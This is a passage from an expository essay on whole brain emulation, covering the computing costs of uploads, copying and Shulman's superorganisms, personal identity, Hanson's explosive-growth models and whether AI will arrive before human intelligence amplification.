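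*Neuromodulators*, such as dopamine and many small proteins called neuropeptides, can change what a whole circuit does. Eve Marder showed in lobsters that the same small network produces different patterns of activity depending on which neuromodulators are present. A hungry fly behaves differently from a full one, even though its wiring is the same. Researchers have found at least 500 signalling peptides in the mouse brain, but can track only a handful in a living animal.

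Finally, a connectome records the brain at one moment, while a living brain keeps changing as it learns. An upload with accurate synapses but no rules for changing them might remember its whole past but be unable to form lasting new memories, which would make it of little use as a researcher.

### How much detail is enough?

Some evidence suggests that a fairly simple model could work. Shiu's model gave every neuron the same properties and still made mostly correct predictions. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) took the wiring of part of the fly's visual system as fixed and trained the unknown properties of each cell type until the model could detect motion. The model's neurons then behaved much like the real neurons described in about 25 independent studies, although nobody had trained them to match. Altering the wiring made the model perform worse, so the connectome contributed to its performance,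 unlike in the game demonstrations.

A similar approach has worked in a vertebrate. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) built a very simple model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one zebrafish larva. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish respond to eye position. In these cases, the wiring ruled out so many possibilities that rough estimates of everything else were good enough.

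These successes all involve circuits with a narrow job, most of them in flies. Mineault points out that wiring is similar from fly to fly and drives much of what a fly does, while the mammalian cortex depends far more on learning. A person's knowledge and memories are probably stored in small differences between synapses, so a model that used typical values for each type of cell would lose them. It might produce a working human brain, but not the brain of a particular person.

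Those who expect to need more detail can also point to the parts that most models leave out, including neuropeptides, electrical connections and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Small errors may also add up. A reflex takes a fraction of a second and passes through a few synapses, but an hour of thought takes an enormous number of steps, each dependent on the one before. Real brains tolerate a lot of noise, so errors need not grow without limit, but nobody has run an accurate emulation long enough to find out whether they would.

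Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle the question. They propose collecting everything that might matter (wiring, molecules, recorded activity and responses to stimulation) from the same individual worms, fish and flies. Researchers could then leave out one kind of detail at a time and see when the model stops behaving like the animal. This would show what to look for in a mammal. It might also save a great deal of money, because researchers who slice and image a brain without the right labels may have to start again with another one, which would be impossible when uploading a particular person.

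## What could an uploaded person do that a living one cannot?

Suppose researchers overcome all these problems and create an upload that thinks, remembers and learns just as the original person did. At first it is no more intelligent than that person, but because it is software, its operators can run it faster, copy it and edit it.

### The computing power an upload needs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each neuron. The low figures are for neurons modelled as single points and the high ones for neurons divided into five compartments. For the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, that comes to 0.03 to 0.34 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is a billion billion operations per second) and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. One of the largest AI processors has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing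 the upload would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of them.

The figure for operations is probably much too low. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, gives a human estimate of about 14 exaFLOP/s for the more detailed model, which is 40 times the top of the scaled range. The estimate comes from the data files behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report. The mouse figure apparently leaves out the work of simulating synapses. In the human estimate, simulating the 170 trillion synapses takes 13.6 exaFLOP/s, compared with only 0.3 for the neurons.

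The memory estimate hardly changes, at 2.7 petabytes. The average human neuron has about 2,000 synapses, which at 16 bytes each fill 32 kilobytes, so the mouse figure for memory seems to include them already. (The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices from which these details come, and they describe their own estimates as rough. The multiplication is correct, but the assumptions deserve some caution.)

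All this depends on how much biological detail an upload needs. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap put the requirement at 10^18 operations per second for a network of simple spiking neurons, 10^22 for a detailed model of the neurons' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for a model that also includes their chemistry. The last figure is about 700,000 times the 14 exaFLOP/s above.

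A machine might be able to do the brain's work with far less computing power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, if any method is allowed. That is one 14,000th of what the detailed emulation needs. If Carlsmith is right, an upload would use nearly all its computing power to reproduce how the brain works, which isn't necessary for getting the same results.

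Engineers might recover some of this by training a smaller neural network to imitate the upload. But the smaller network would be a simulation rather than an emulation. It might match the person's behaviour well over the next few seconds but still diverge from it over months.

### Why it would be hard to run one quickly

Moving data is a bigger problem than calculating. A standard brain simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so the processors have to read and update every synapse 10,000 times for each simulated second. At 16 bytes per synapse, they would have to read 27 exabytes every second to keep up with a living brain. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reads about 3 terabytes per second, so reading the data that fast would take about 9 million of them. The calculations alone would take about 209,000, and holding the data in memory would take 34,000.

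This mismatch has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak calculating speed of hardware has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, calculation becomes 243 times as fast, memory about 10 times and links about 5 times.

Most of the updates are unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a typical synapse is idle for more than 99.9% of the steps. An *event-driven* simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, using a single calculation to work out how its state has changed since the last spike. By the memo's estimate, this would reduce the total calculation by a factor of 10 to 50, and the movement of data by even more.

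The number of chips would then depend mainly on how much memory they have. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 H100s, which would rent for about $40,000 an hour. The estimate includes the extra memory an upload needs to learn, but assumes that engineers can discard many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons also estimates 20,000 chips, though for the simplest kind of neuron, and expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data.

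Chips simulating a brain at normal speed have 100 microseconds to complete each step, and at five times that speed they have 20. If 20,000 chips share the work, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate a step, which leaves 9 for exchanging spikes with other chips. At ten times normal speed, each step would last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone. The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed. More chips would shorten the calculation, but at a hundred times human speed each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to make a round trip between chips.

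This limit may be too strict, because it assumes that all the chips must exchange spikes at every step. In a real brain, a signal takes a millisecond or more to reach a neuron in another region. Chips that handle different regions could therefore exchange messages every tenth step without changing the result, and some simulation software already does something similar. Chips designed for the purpose might also do better. Intel's Hala Point, a brain-inspired computer, can hold 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses, though it would take 1,300 such machines to hold as many synapses as a human brain has.

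The speed of light also limits how fast an upload could run. Vinge's example of a weakly superhuman mind runs a million times faster than a human one. At that speed, a signal that takes 10 milliseconds to cross the brain would have to cross the computer in 10 nanoseconds, in which time light travels three metres. Nobody can fit thousands of today's processors into a space that small, so such a speed-up would need a completely different kind of hardware.

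Simulations on this scale have so far run much slower than a living brain. In 2021, Yamazaki and colleagues ran a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons 578 times slower than real time, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Lu and colleagues' later model of 86 billion neurons ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 chips. It had only about 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. At the model's slowest speed, an upload would take about four months to live through one day.

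Even five times human speed would be valuable. A mathematician could do a year's work in about ten weeks. A biologist who spends half of each project waiting for cells to grow would finish projects only 1.67 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

### Copying an expert

Operators would copy an upload by pausing it, saving the state of every neuron and synapse, and loading the file onto another set of processors. Sending 2.7 petabytes over a one-terabit-per-second link takes six hours. An engineer may need ten years to train, but every copy of an uploaded engineer would start work with that training complete, a faster and fuller transfer of skill than any living expert can manage.

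Hardware would limit how many copies could run at once. Each would need 20,000 H100s, so a thousand copies would need 20 million, about half of the world's AI computing power forecast in the memo for the end of 2026. Storing copies would be much cheaper. At ordinary cloud prices of about $20 per terabyte per month, storing one upload would cost $54,000 a month, only a little more than running it for an hour.

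A thousand copies also know the same things and share the same blind spots. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, a vote among all thousand would be worth little more than one independent opinion. They would do much better to divide up the work where possible. Each could design one component of a machine, for example, but they might all overlook the same flaw in the overall plan.

Merging the copies again afterwards would let one person remember what all of them had learned, but nobody knows how to do this. Each copy would have changed a different set of synapses, and the brain stores many memories in overlapping sets, so adding the changes together might scramble the memories. AI engineers can sometimes merge neural networks that started out identical and were then trained separately by averaging them. That offers some hope, but copies of a brain would also grow new connections, which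 would make their parts harder to match up.

Without merging, the copies would have to tell each other what they had learned, as ordinary colleagues do. The only quicker way would be to duplicate the copy that had learned the most and delete the others.

### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that uploads who accepted being ended in this way would have an enormous advantage. People's output varies a great deal with tiredness, boredom and distraction. The operators of an upload could save its state regularly and find the saved state in which it worked best. For each short task, they would start a copy from that state, already rested and focused, and delete it when the task was done.

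For a longer job, one copy could study the problem first. The operators could then save its state again and start many copies from that point, each doing part of the job. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times for work that takes less than about an hour. The drawback is that an enormous number of copies would have short lives.

Most people would presumably refuse to live like that. Shulman used *superorganism* to mean a group of related uploads who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for aims they share, as worker bees do for the hive. He suggested several reasons why an upload might agree. Some people think psychological similarity is what matters in survival, so being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before might seem no worse to them than forgetting an evening out. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as a soldier does,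 especially if other copies would carry on their projects.

Shared aims would also make it easier to know whom to trust, which is a problem in every human organisation. Operators could test copies of one saved state exhaustively, including with staged temptations, and then start the trusted version as often as they liked. Copies that lived for years might develop different values, so these copies would agree to be deleted before that could happen. Shulman imagined two countries that distrust each other enforcing a treaty with joint teams of such copies. Each side would allow the teams onto its territory because they would regularly return to a saved state and forget any secrets they had learned.

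The argument has a gap, because the copy that faces deletion is in a slightly different state from the one that was tested and has a more immediate reason to object. If an hour's work taught it something it badly wanted to keep, it might change its mind, and so might every other copy given the same task. Shulman would probably answer that competition favours lineages whose copies still accept deletion. A modest advantage in productivity could let them outbid others for computers, so they might eventually make up most of the population even if they were rare at first.

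The copies of one person in a superorganism would be very good at carrying out a plan together, but the group would still have that person's blind spots unless it recruited copies of other people.

### Editing by trial and error

Running an uploaded mind faster or copying it does not change the quality of the mind. Creating what Vinge called strong superhumanity would require changing the mind itself.

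Uploads would be far better subjects for experiments than living people. Researchers could start two copies from the same saved state, change one thing in one of them, and attribute any later difference to that change. They could observe every neuron and undo a mistake by reloading the saved state. Shulman imagined teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, and using the best as the starting point for the next generation. Researchers might also alter the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes.

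An upload's brain would not have to fit through a birth canal or run on a few hundred calories a day, so researchers could try changes that evolution could not make under those limits, such as adding neurons.

Anyone adding neurons to an upload would have to know where to put them and what to connect them to. They could have a working upload and still not know this, because people can copy a machine exactly without understanding it. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, describes a $100,000 prize for the first real demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain. Someone who can't find a memory in the brain's wiring is unlikely to know which connections to change to improve a person's reasoning.

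Experience with drugs suggests that blind changes would usually do harm. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, make it harder to form memories, and antidepressants alter how people process emotion. The 2026 memo points out that making someone substantially smarter would be a much larger intervention than either. Shulman also expected most alterations to leave the upload impaired or mentally ill.

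Trial and error can succeed without understanding, but it needs many trials. If one alteration in a thousand helps, researchers who tested a thousand would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. At $40,000 an hour per copy, running all thousand altered copies for a day would cost nearly $1 billion. Some effects would take much longer than a day to appear, especially if the change affected how the upload learns.

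That brings back the fixed delay that limits other kinds of human enhancement, though uploads could shorten it. Suppose each improvement needs a trial that lasts five years from the subject's point of view. In the earlier example, living people needed at least 85 years for a thousandfold gain. Uploads running at five times human speed would need at least 17 years, and at a hundred times human speed they could need as little as ten months. Nobody has any evidence that researchers could find a large improvement every time. Even if they could, whether editing could lead to anything as sudden as a singularity would depend on the engineering limits on upload speed.

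The main ethical objection concerns the failed versions. If uploads are conscious, a programme of this kind would create many people with damaged minds, some of them in great distress, and then delete them. Shulman considered deletion essential to such experiments, because the researchers would need the hardware for the next attempt. The original person could consent in advance, but the copies would suffer the consequences, and a badly damaged copy might be unable to give or withdraw consent. Researchers could limit the harm by making small changes and stopping early, but both precautions would slow the search.

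### Would an upload be conscious?

Functionalists think a mind depends on how its parts interact, not on what they are made of, so an accurate upload would be conscious. Chalmers supports this conclusion with a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to either vanish suddenly when some small part was replaced or fade while the person sincerely kept reporting vivid experiences. Chalmers finds both so implausible that he expects consciousness to survive.

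People who hold biological views reply that consciousness may depend on what living tissue does physically. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. On this view, an upload could talk fluently about feelings without having any. Chalmers's thought experiment has less force here because a chip wired into a living brain produces real electrical signals, while a program only calculates what they would be.

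An upload's testimony couldn't settle whether it is conscious, because an accurate copy of a person who claims to be conscious would make the same claim whether or not it was true.

### Would it be the same person?

An upload could be conscious without being the person who was copied. Those who think a person is a living organism, such as the philosopher Eric Olson, conclude that the person dies when the organism does. On this view, slicing the brain to scan it would kill the person, and the upload would be someone new with that person's memories.

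Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is "Relation R", not identity. Relation R consists of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, and overlapping chains of them. Copying shows why he separated it from identity. If operators start two copies of one person, the copies are two people, so they can't both be identical to the original. Yet each has everything that would have counted as survival if the other had not existed, so on Parfit's view the original has lost nothing that matters.

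Chalmers found strong arguments on both sides of whether an upload would be the same person as the original. If a scanner left the original unharmed, the upload would clearly be a second person, and it is hard to see how killing the original would turn the upload into the first. But if surgeons replaced a brain one percent at a time, it would be hard to say when the person died. He was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, which he considered the safest method, but the methods researchers are developing require slicing up a dead brain.

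The table shows how much of the case for uploads depends on these questions. In each row, the upload works as well as the person did.

| If the upload is | Could it still run faster and make copies? | Who has become more capable? | Would failed edits harm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious and the same person | Yes | The person who was scanned | Yes |
| Conscious but a different person | Yes | Nobody, though a capable new person exists | Yes |
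| Not conscious | Yes | Nobody, though people have a capable new machine | Probably not |

Only the first row describes intelligence amplification in the strict sense. In the other two, the original person gains nothing and has probably died. But the feedback loop would run at the same speed in all three, because its speed depends on how well the upload can design the next improvement, not on who the upload is.

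Some failures would make the upload lose both its identity and its usefulness. Without the person's memories, for example, it would fail Parfit's test and lack the person's expertise.

Superorganisms depend on what the uploads believe about identity. A copy of someone who thinks deletion is death will resist it, even if Parfit was correct. Philosophers disagree widely on the question. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which they considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. In the 2020 edition of the survey, just over half said that uploading would be death, and just over a quarter said that the person would survive.

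These doubts would keep many people from volunteering, but a single willing expert could supply every copy.

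## Would uploads cause explosive growth?

If one willing expert could be copied any number of times, employers could add skilled workers just by buying more computers. Factories can make computers far faster than people can raise and educate children. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that this would make the world economy grow many times faster than it does now, even if no upload were cleverer than the person it came from.

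Economists who study the question often call growth *explosive* if world output rises by more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years. The latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020).

### Workers made in factories

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argues that the economy grows slowly today because workers multiply more slowly than machines. Factories can double a stock of machines in weeks or months, but the extra machines are of little use without extra people to work with them, so growth comes mainly from innovation. If factories could also make workers, the economy could grow simply by making more of everything. With uploads as workers, output would pay for computers to run more uploads, which would produce more output.

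A slower version of this loop drove growth for most of history. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that extra output led to more people, who produced still more, so growth sped up over ten thousand years. In the late nineteenth century, families began to have fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer led to more workers. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Uploads would restore the loop, and a new copy could start work within hours instead of after twenty years of childhood and school.

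The simplest equation for such an economy is

Y = a × K

Here Y is output per year, K is the stock of everything that factories can make, including the computers that run the uploads, and a is how much each unit of K produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, K grows at a rate of s × a, and so do output and the number of uploads. The doubling time is

0.69 / (s × a)

If uploads and their factories produce goods worth their own cost every year and the economy reinvests half of that output, it grows at 50% a year and doubles in about 17 months. For the economy to double every month, the uploads and factories would have to produce goods worth their own cost about every three weeks. This calculation assumes that nothing wears out and that land, energy and raw materials never run short.

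The economy might well reinvest more than half. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that people's impatience to consume normally limits investment, but that with high enough returns the only limit would be the world's wealth.

### Hanson's growth equation

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, also from 1998, uses a more cautious equation:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

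L is labour, by people or by machines that can replace them. M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, and A is the level of technology. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, and Hanson set them at α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. They sum to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%, as might happen if land were scarce. He also assumed that the population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1% a year, and computers halve in price every two years, a continuous fall of about 34.7% a year.

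While people do all the labour, output grows at a rate of

(1% + α × 1.5% + γ × 34.7%) / (1 − β − γ) = 4.3% a year

which doubles it every 16 years. Once machines can do every job, labour becomes one more thing that gets cheaper with computers. The exponent α then multiplies the fall in computer prices instead of the growth in population:

(1% + (α + γ) × 34.7%) / (1 − β − α − γ) = 45% a year

Output now doubles every 18 months. If some customers insist on being served by a human, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

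Nearly all of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, the economy would take almost three years to double. If they stopped falling, it would grow by 4.3% a year, no faster than before the machines arrived. The simpler equation doesn't need falling prices because it has no diminishing returns. Whether copying workers alone is enough to cause explosive growth therefore depends on how much shortages of land, energy and materials would limit an economy with plenty of labour.

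Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. There, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. This version is too sensitive to be a useful forecast, since so small a change makes growth nearly fifteen times as fast. Hanson relied on the more conservative version.

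### What would happen to wages

Copying would also push wages down. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. She agrees if the copy could earn enough, after repaying a loan for its hardware, to have a life worth living. If wages stay above that level, she or one of her copies will agree again. A few uploads who reason this way would be enough to bring the pay for contract law down to roughly the lowest wage any of them will accept, and most contract lawyers would then be copies of the one who accepts it.

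Other lawyers could refuse to be copied, but refusing would not protect their wages. Investors would look for capable people willing to work for very little, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Hanson expected this selection to change the upload population's values quickly. Uploads who valued life even when it was hard would multiply, leaving those who disliked being copied as a shrinking minority.

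Hanson thought total wealth would rise even as wages fell, so people who owned part of it could gain. In his 1998 model, wages fall as fast as computer prices. Someone who earned $50,000 a year at the start would earn about $1,600 after ten years. But $50,000 in savings that grew as fast as the economy would be worth about $5 million by then. People with no savings would be ruined unless somebody shared the gains with them. Hanson preferred to tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than ban uploads, though he admitted that political systems often fail to make such deals.

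### Inferring the next growth rate from past ones

Hanson's best-known forecast is for faster growth than his equation implies. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016; "em" is short for "emulation"), he estimates from economic history that the economy would double every month or so.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) used 54 estimates of world output spanning two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economist Brad De Long had inferred it from population size. This is reasonable where nearly everyone lives close to subsistence, because twice as many people then produce about twice as much. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer population estimates and fitted a curve with a few successive periods of steady growth, each at a faster rate than the last.

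| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The industrial figure of 6.3 years is much shorter than any doubling time the world economy has had, because in the fitted curve the industrial revolution is a slow transition that was only half finished in 2020.

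The forecast depends on the choice of curve. Another curve fitted the data almost equally well. It put the industrial doubling time at 15 years and the next doubling time at between under three weeks and four years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson (2008) combined the 15-year figure with past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and got a next doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months.

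Hanson tested both curves by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The curve with the 15-year doubling time predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The curve he preferred predicted 22-fold growth. It also implies that world output should have doubled in about 13 years after 2000, but the doubling took 19.

The human economy has made only two such jumps, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson conceded that the data on animals, hunters and early farmers are pretty poor. If the estimate of the world's population in AD 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is quite possible, the apparent speed-up in growth after that date could be an illusion. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* complained that people in this debate, including Hanson, rarely measure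 systematically how well their curves fit.

The same data also fit Roodman's view that growth has accelerated continuously rather than in separate eras, with the economy growing faster as it gets larger. Holden Karnofsky compared the two views in *A note on historical economic growth* and found that both imply a dramatic acceleration this century. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on much the same uncertain estimates of ancient populations.

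Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that uploads would cause the next jump. Hanson gave a separate argument for uploads. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a small part of the economy, so a breakthrough in any one would do little for total output. About two-thirds of all income is wages, so a technology that replaced human labour would affect nearly everything.

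### Bottlenecks, bans and docile workers

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, rejects the forecast. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), he wrote that the world economy would never double in a year, much less in a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson's account of the argument, quotes Caplan's examples, including zoning laws, other regulation, and shortages of natural resources and good locations. Caplan would be amazed if uploads even doubled the growth rate.

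Hanson replied that growth rates had already jumped more than fiftyfold twice. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such jumps are impossible, but it doesn't show that the bottlenecks Caplan named would be overcome. Caplan's claim that the economy would never double in a year would still be true if it doubled every 18 months, which is more than ten times as fast as it grows today.

A bottleneck matters less if people can find a way around it. Hanson's equation assumes that more of one input can always partly make up for a shortage of another. Suppose human workers earn 5% of income and their number stays fixed while everything else increases a thousandfold. Under that kind of equation, with constant returns to scale, output would rise about 700-fold. If human work were as hard to replace as Demirer and colleagues found in programming, output would rise only 2.7-fold. Uploads could do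 nearly all human mental work, so the input that stays fixed is more likely to be land, a scarce metal, or work that the law reserves for living people.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast factories could multiply if capable AI did all the thinking. Uploads could fill the same role. Better direction of human workers might raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and factories run entirely by robots might then copy themselves about once a year with present technology. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. These estimates are tentative, but they suggest that monthly doubling would need better machines as well as more workers. Forethought thinks nanotechnology, which builds things from very small parts, might eventually cut the doubling time to days or weeks.

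Governments could also forbid uploads. Hanson expected that without a world government, a ban would only delay them, because some country would allow them and large profits would support a black market. Suppose a country with 1% of the world economy allowed uploads and doubled its output every 18 months while the rest of the world doubled every 16 years. It would overtake the rest combined in about 11 years. That would put strong pressure on other countries to follow. But the country would need many advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so the countries that host those companies might be able to enforce a ban.

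In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine objections of this kind, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. That caution should apply at least as strongly to uploads, because people might be more reluctant to create and sell them.

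Caplan's other main objection is that he expects employers to copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who obey without complaint, and to treat the copies as slaves. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says that if he is right, at least 90% of the book's details are wrong. Hanson answered that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers are not especially productive today. Caplan pointed to Soviet nuclear scientists, who did brilliant work under coercion.

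The disagreement matters much more for how uploads would live than for growth. Docile slaves and willing workers would both multiply as fast as factories could build computers. Growth would be slower if capable people refused to be copied, or if copies refused to work for less than a comfortable wage. But Hanson's lawyer example shows that a few people who agreed to be copied, and whose copies would work for less, could be enough, and the employers Caplan describes would look for them.

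### Which obstacle falls last

Hanson's models do not determine how abruptly growth would begin, which depends on whether scanning, neuroscience or computing power is the last to be ready.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the change would be gradual, because uploads would be possible before they were cheap enough for most work. Running an upload on today's chips would cost an estimated $40,000 an hour, while a human expert might charge $100 an hour. If computer prices halved every two years, the upload would take about 17 years to match the expert's price. Employers would use uploads first for the few people whose time is extraordinarily valuable, and everyone else would have years of warning.

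If scanning or neuroscience is the last technology to be ready, cheap computers would already be available. Researchers call this a *hardware overhang*. The AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 uploads, even if they were used for nothing else. After twenty years, the world's supply could run about 2 million if it doubled every two years, or about 2 billion if it doubled every year. The first successful upload could then be copied as fast as its owners could obtain chips.

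These two cases would still differ in who the uploads were. If scanning came last, the first scan would probably be very expensive, and almost all the uploads might be copies of one person or a few. If neuroscience came last, researchers might already have stored many detailed scans that nobody could run. A single discovery would then bring all those people back at once, with a much wider range of skills.

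Shulman and Sandberg developed the argument mainly for AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). Sandberg and Bostrom had already considered the order of technologies in their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. As Sandberg summarised the result in *Why early singularities are softer*, people who think software is easy should expect an early singularity that at first grows only as fast as hardware improves, while those who think it is hard should expect a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

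Sandberg thought sharp transitions were more dangerous because societies would be unprepared and whoever came first would have a large advantage. Among other things, he suggested working harder on scanning and neuroscience now, so that hardware would be the last obstacle to uploads. Hanson had similarly argued in 1994 that delaying uploads would make the change more sudden and more unequal, because the first people uploaded could run faster and make more copies before anyone else caught up.

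An overhang does not guarantee a sudden jump in output. The chips would already have other users, and the owners of uploads would have to outbid them. Hanson also noted that workers learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, so a labour market takes time to absorb newcomers. Thinking faster might not help uploads learn much sooner at first, because their colleagues would still work at human speed. Salamon (2011) expects spare hardware to let AI systems run much faster than people, but uploads may not be able to do the same because their chips would need to exchange signals. In that case, surplus chips would add more workers rather than much faster ones.

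### More minds without better minds

Hanson's growth models don't require anyone to become more intelligent. A billion copies of today's lawyers and engineers could cause an economic explosion without the intelligence explosion that Good described, because the smartest mind could still be about as smart as the smartest person alive.

Hanson sees no reason to expect intelligence that improves intelligence to greatly speed up growth, unless someone has strong additional arguments. He points out that people can imagine thousands of feedback loops, but only a handful have ever greatly increased the growth rate. For example, denser cities produce more innovation, and innovation produces taller buildings that make cities denser. Workers made in factories, by contrast, do speed up growth in standard economic theory.

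According to the description of their interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Erdil and Besiroglu find an intelligence explosion implausible but expect AI to make the economy double every year or two. Forethought instead expects an intelligence explosion in software first, then a slower industrial explosion.

The two explosions could also be connected, since some of the extra workers would be researchers looking for ways to improve minds. But discovery doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. Sandberg thought 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Economists often represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. If the power is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries only ten times as fast, even before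 ideas get harder to find.

Recent work on AI that does AI research concerns the same problem. Davidson and Houlden (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, 2025) modelled automated researchers that improve AI software without better hardware, assuming diminishing returns to adding more researchers. They guessed that there was a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under one year, but only a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. So even people who take an intelligence explosion seriously do not necessarily expect it to last long.

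These researchers might also run short of computing power, because AI research needs large experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied this using a decade of data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, adding researchers without adding computing power would soon stop helping. Four companies are too few to show which version is right.

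The chip shortage could be worse for uploads trying to improve uploads, because each uploaded researcher, unlike a human one, would need as many chips to run as an uploaded subject in an experiment. With enough chips for 2,000 uploads, a project that employed 1,500 of them as researchers could test only 500 altered minds at a time. An economic explosion would ease the shortage by increasing the supply of chips, but a chip factory now takes several years to build. Until uploads could shorten that time, adding uploaded researchers would leave fewer chips for experiments.

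## Will AI arrive before the human routes do?

The chips that uploads would need already run AI, and companies use many of them to build better AI. If AI surpasses people first, it could start an intelligence explosion before anyone is uploaded or radically amplified in some other way. Vinge expected the opposite in 1993, when he wrote that intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier road to superhumanity than pure AI.

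### What became of the easier road

Many of the projects Vinge recommended went ahead. He asked for interfaces that would free people from sitting in front of a computer, and billions of people now carry smartphones. He wanted tools that combine an artist's judgement with a computer's ability to produce images, and image generators do something close to that. For a few years, teams of people and chess engines played better than any person or engine alone. That is the closest his claim has come to succeeding, but it happened only in chess, and the engines soon caught up.

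Vinge thought IA would be easier mainly because it could build on a working mind, while AI researchers would first have to find out "what we really are". Researchers got around this by training language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and they still only partly understand how the models work. AI could therefore also build on solutions that evolution and culture had already produced in people, because people had written down so much of what they knew.

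People working on brains needed to understand how brains work, which Vinge had hoped they could avoid. Nobody can write an idea into a brain without knowing which neurons to stimulate, or improve an upload without knowing what to change. Experiments on brains are also slow and dangerous, whereas a company can train a flawed AI model, delete it and start again.

AI attracted far more money and people than the human routes, partly because it was easier to turn into products. Companies earned money from AI in search, translation and chatbots long before it could do research, while a brain implant earns nothing from healthy customers until it is safe and useful enough to justify surgery. The difference in resources could still explain AI's lead. Brain emulation is a tiny field, and nobody knows what a hundred times as many researchers would have achieved.

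Some people doubted the human routes early on. A contributor to an old mailing-list discussion titled *Singularity* called intelligence enhancement "a Slow Horizon" with a relatively long takeoff time. In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) kept his dates and still listed IA as a path, but he wrote that in this context biological life "doesn't have legs". He noted that a network can include at most a few billion people, while its machines have much more room to grow. He also paraphrased the novelist David Brin's idea that computers supply the processing power and people supply the desires and goals. People could fill that role without becoming more intelligent.

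### How much AI research AI does

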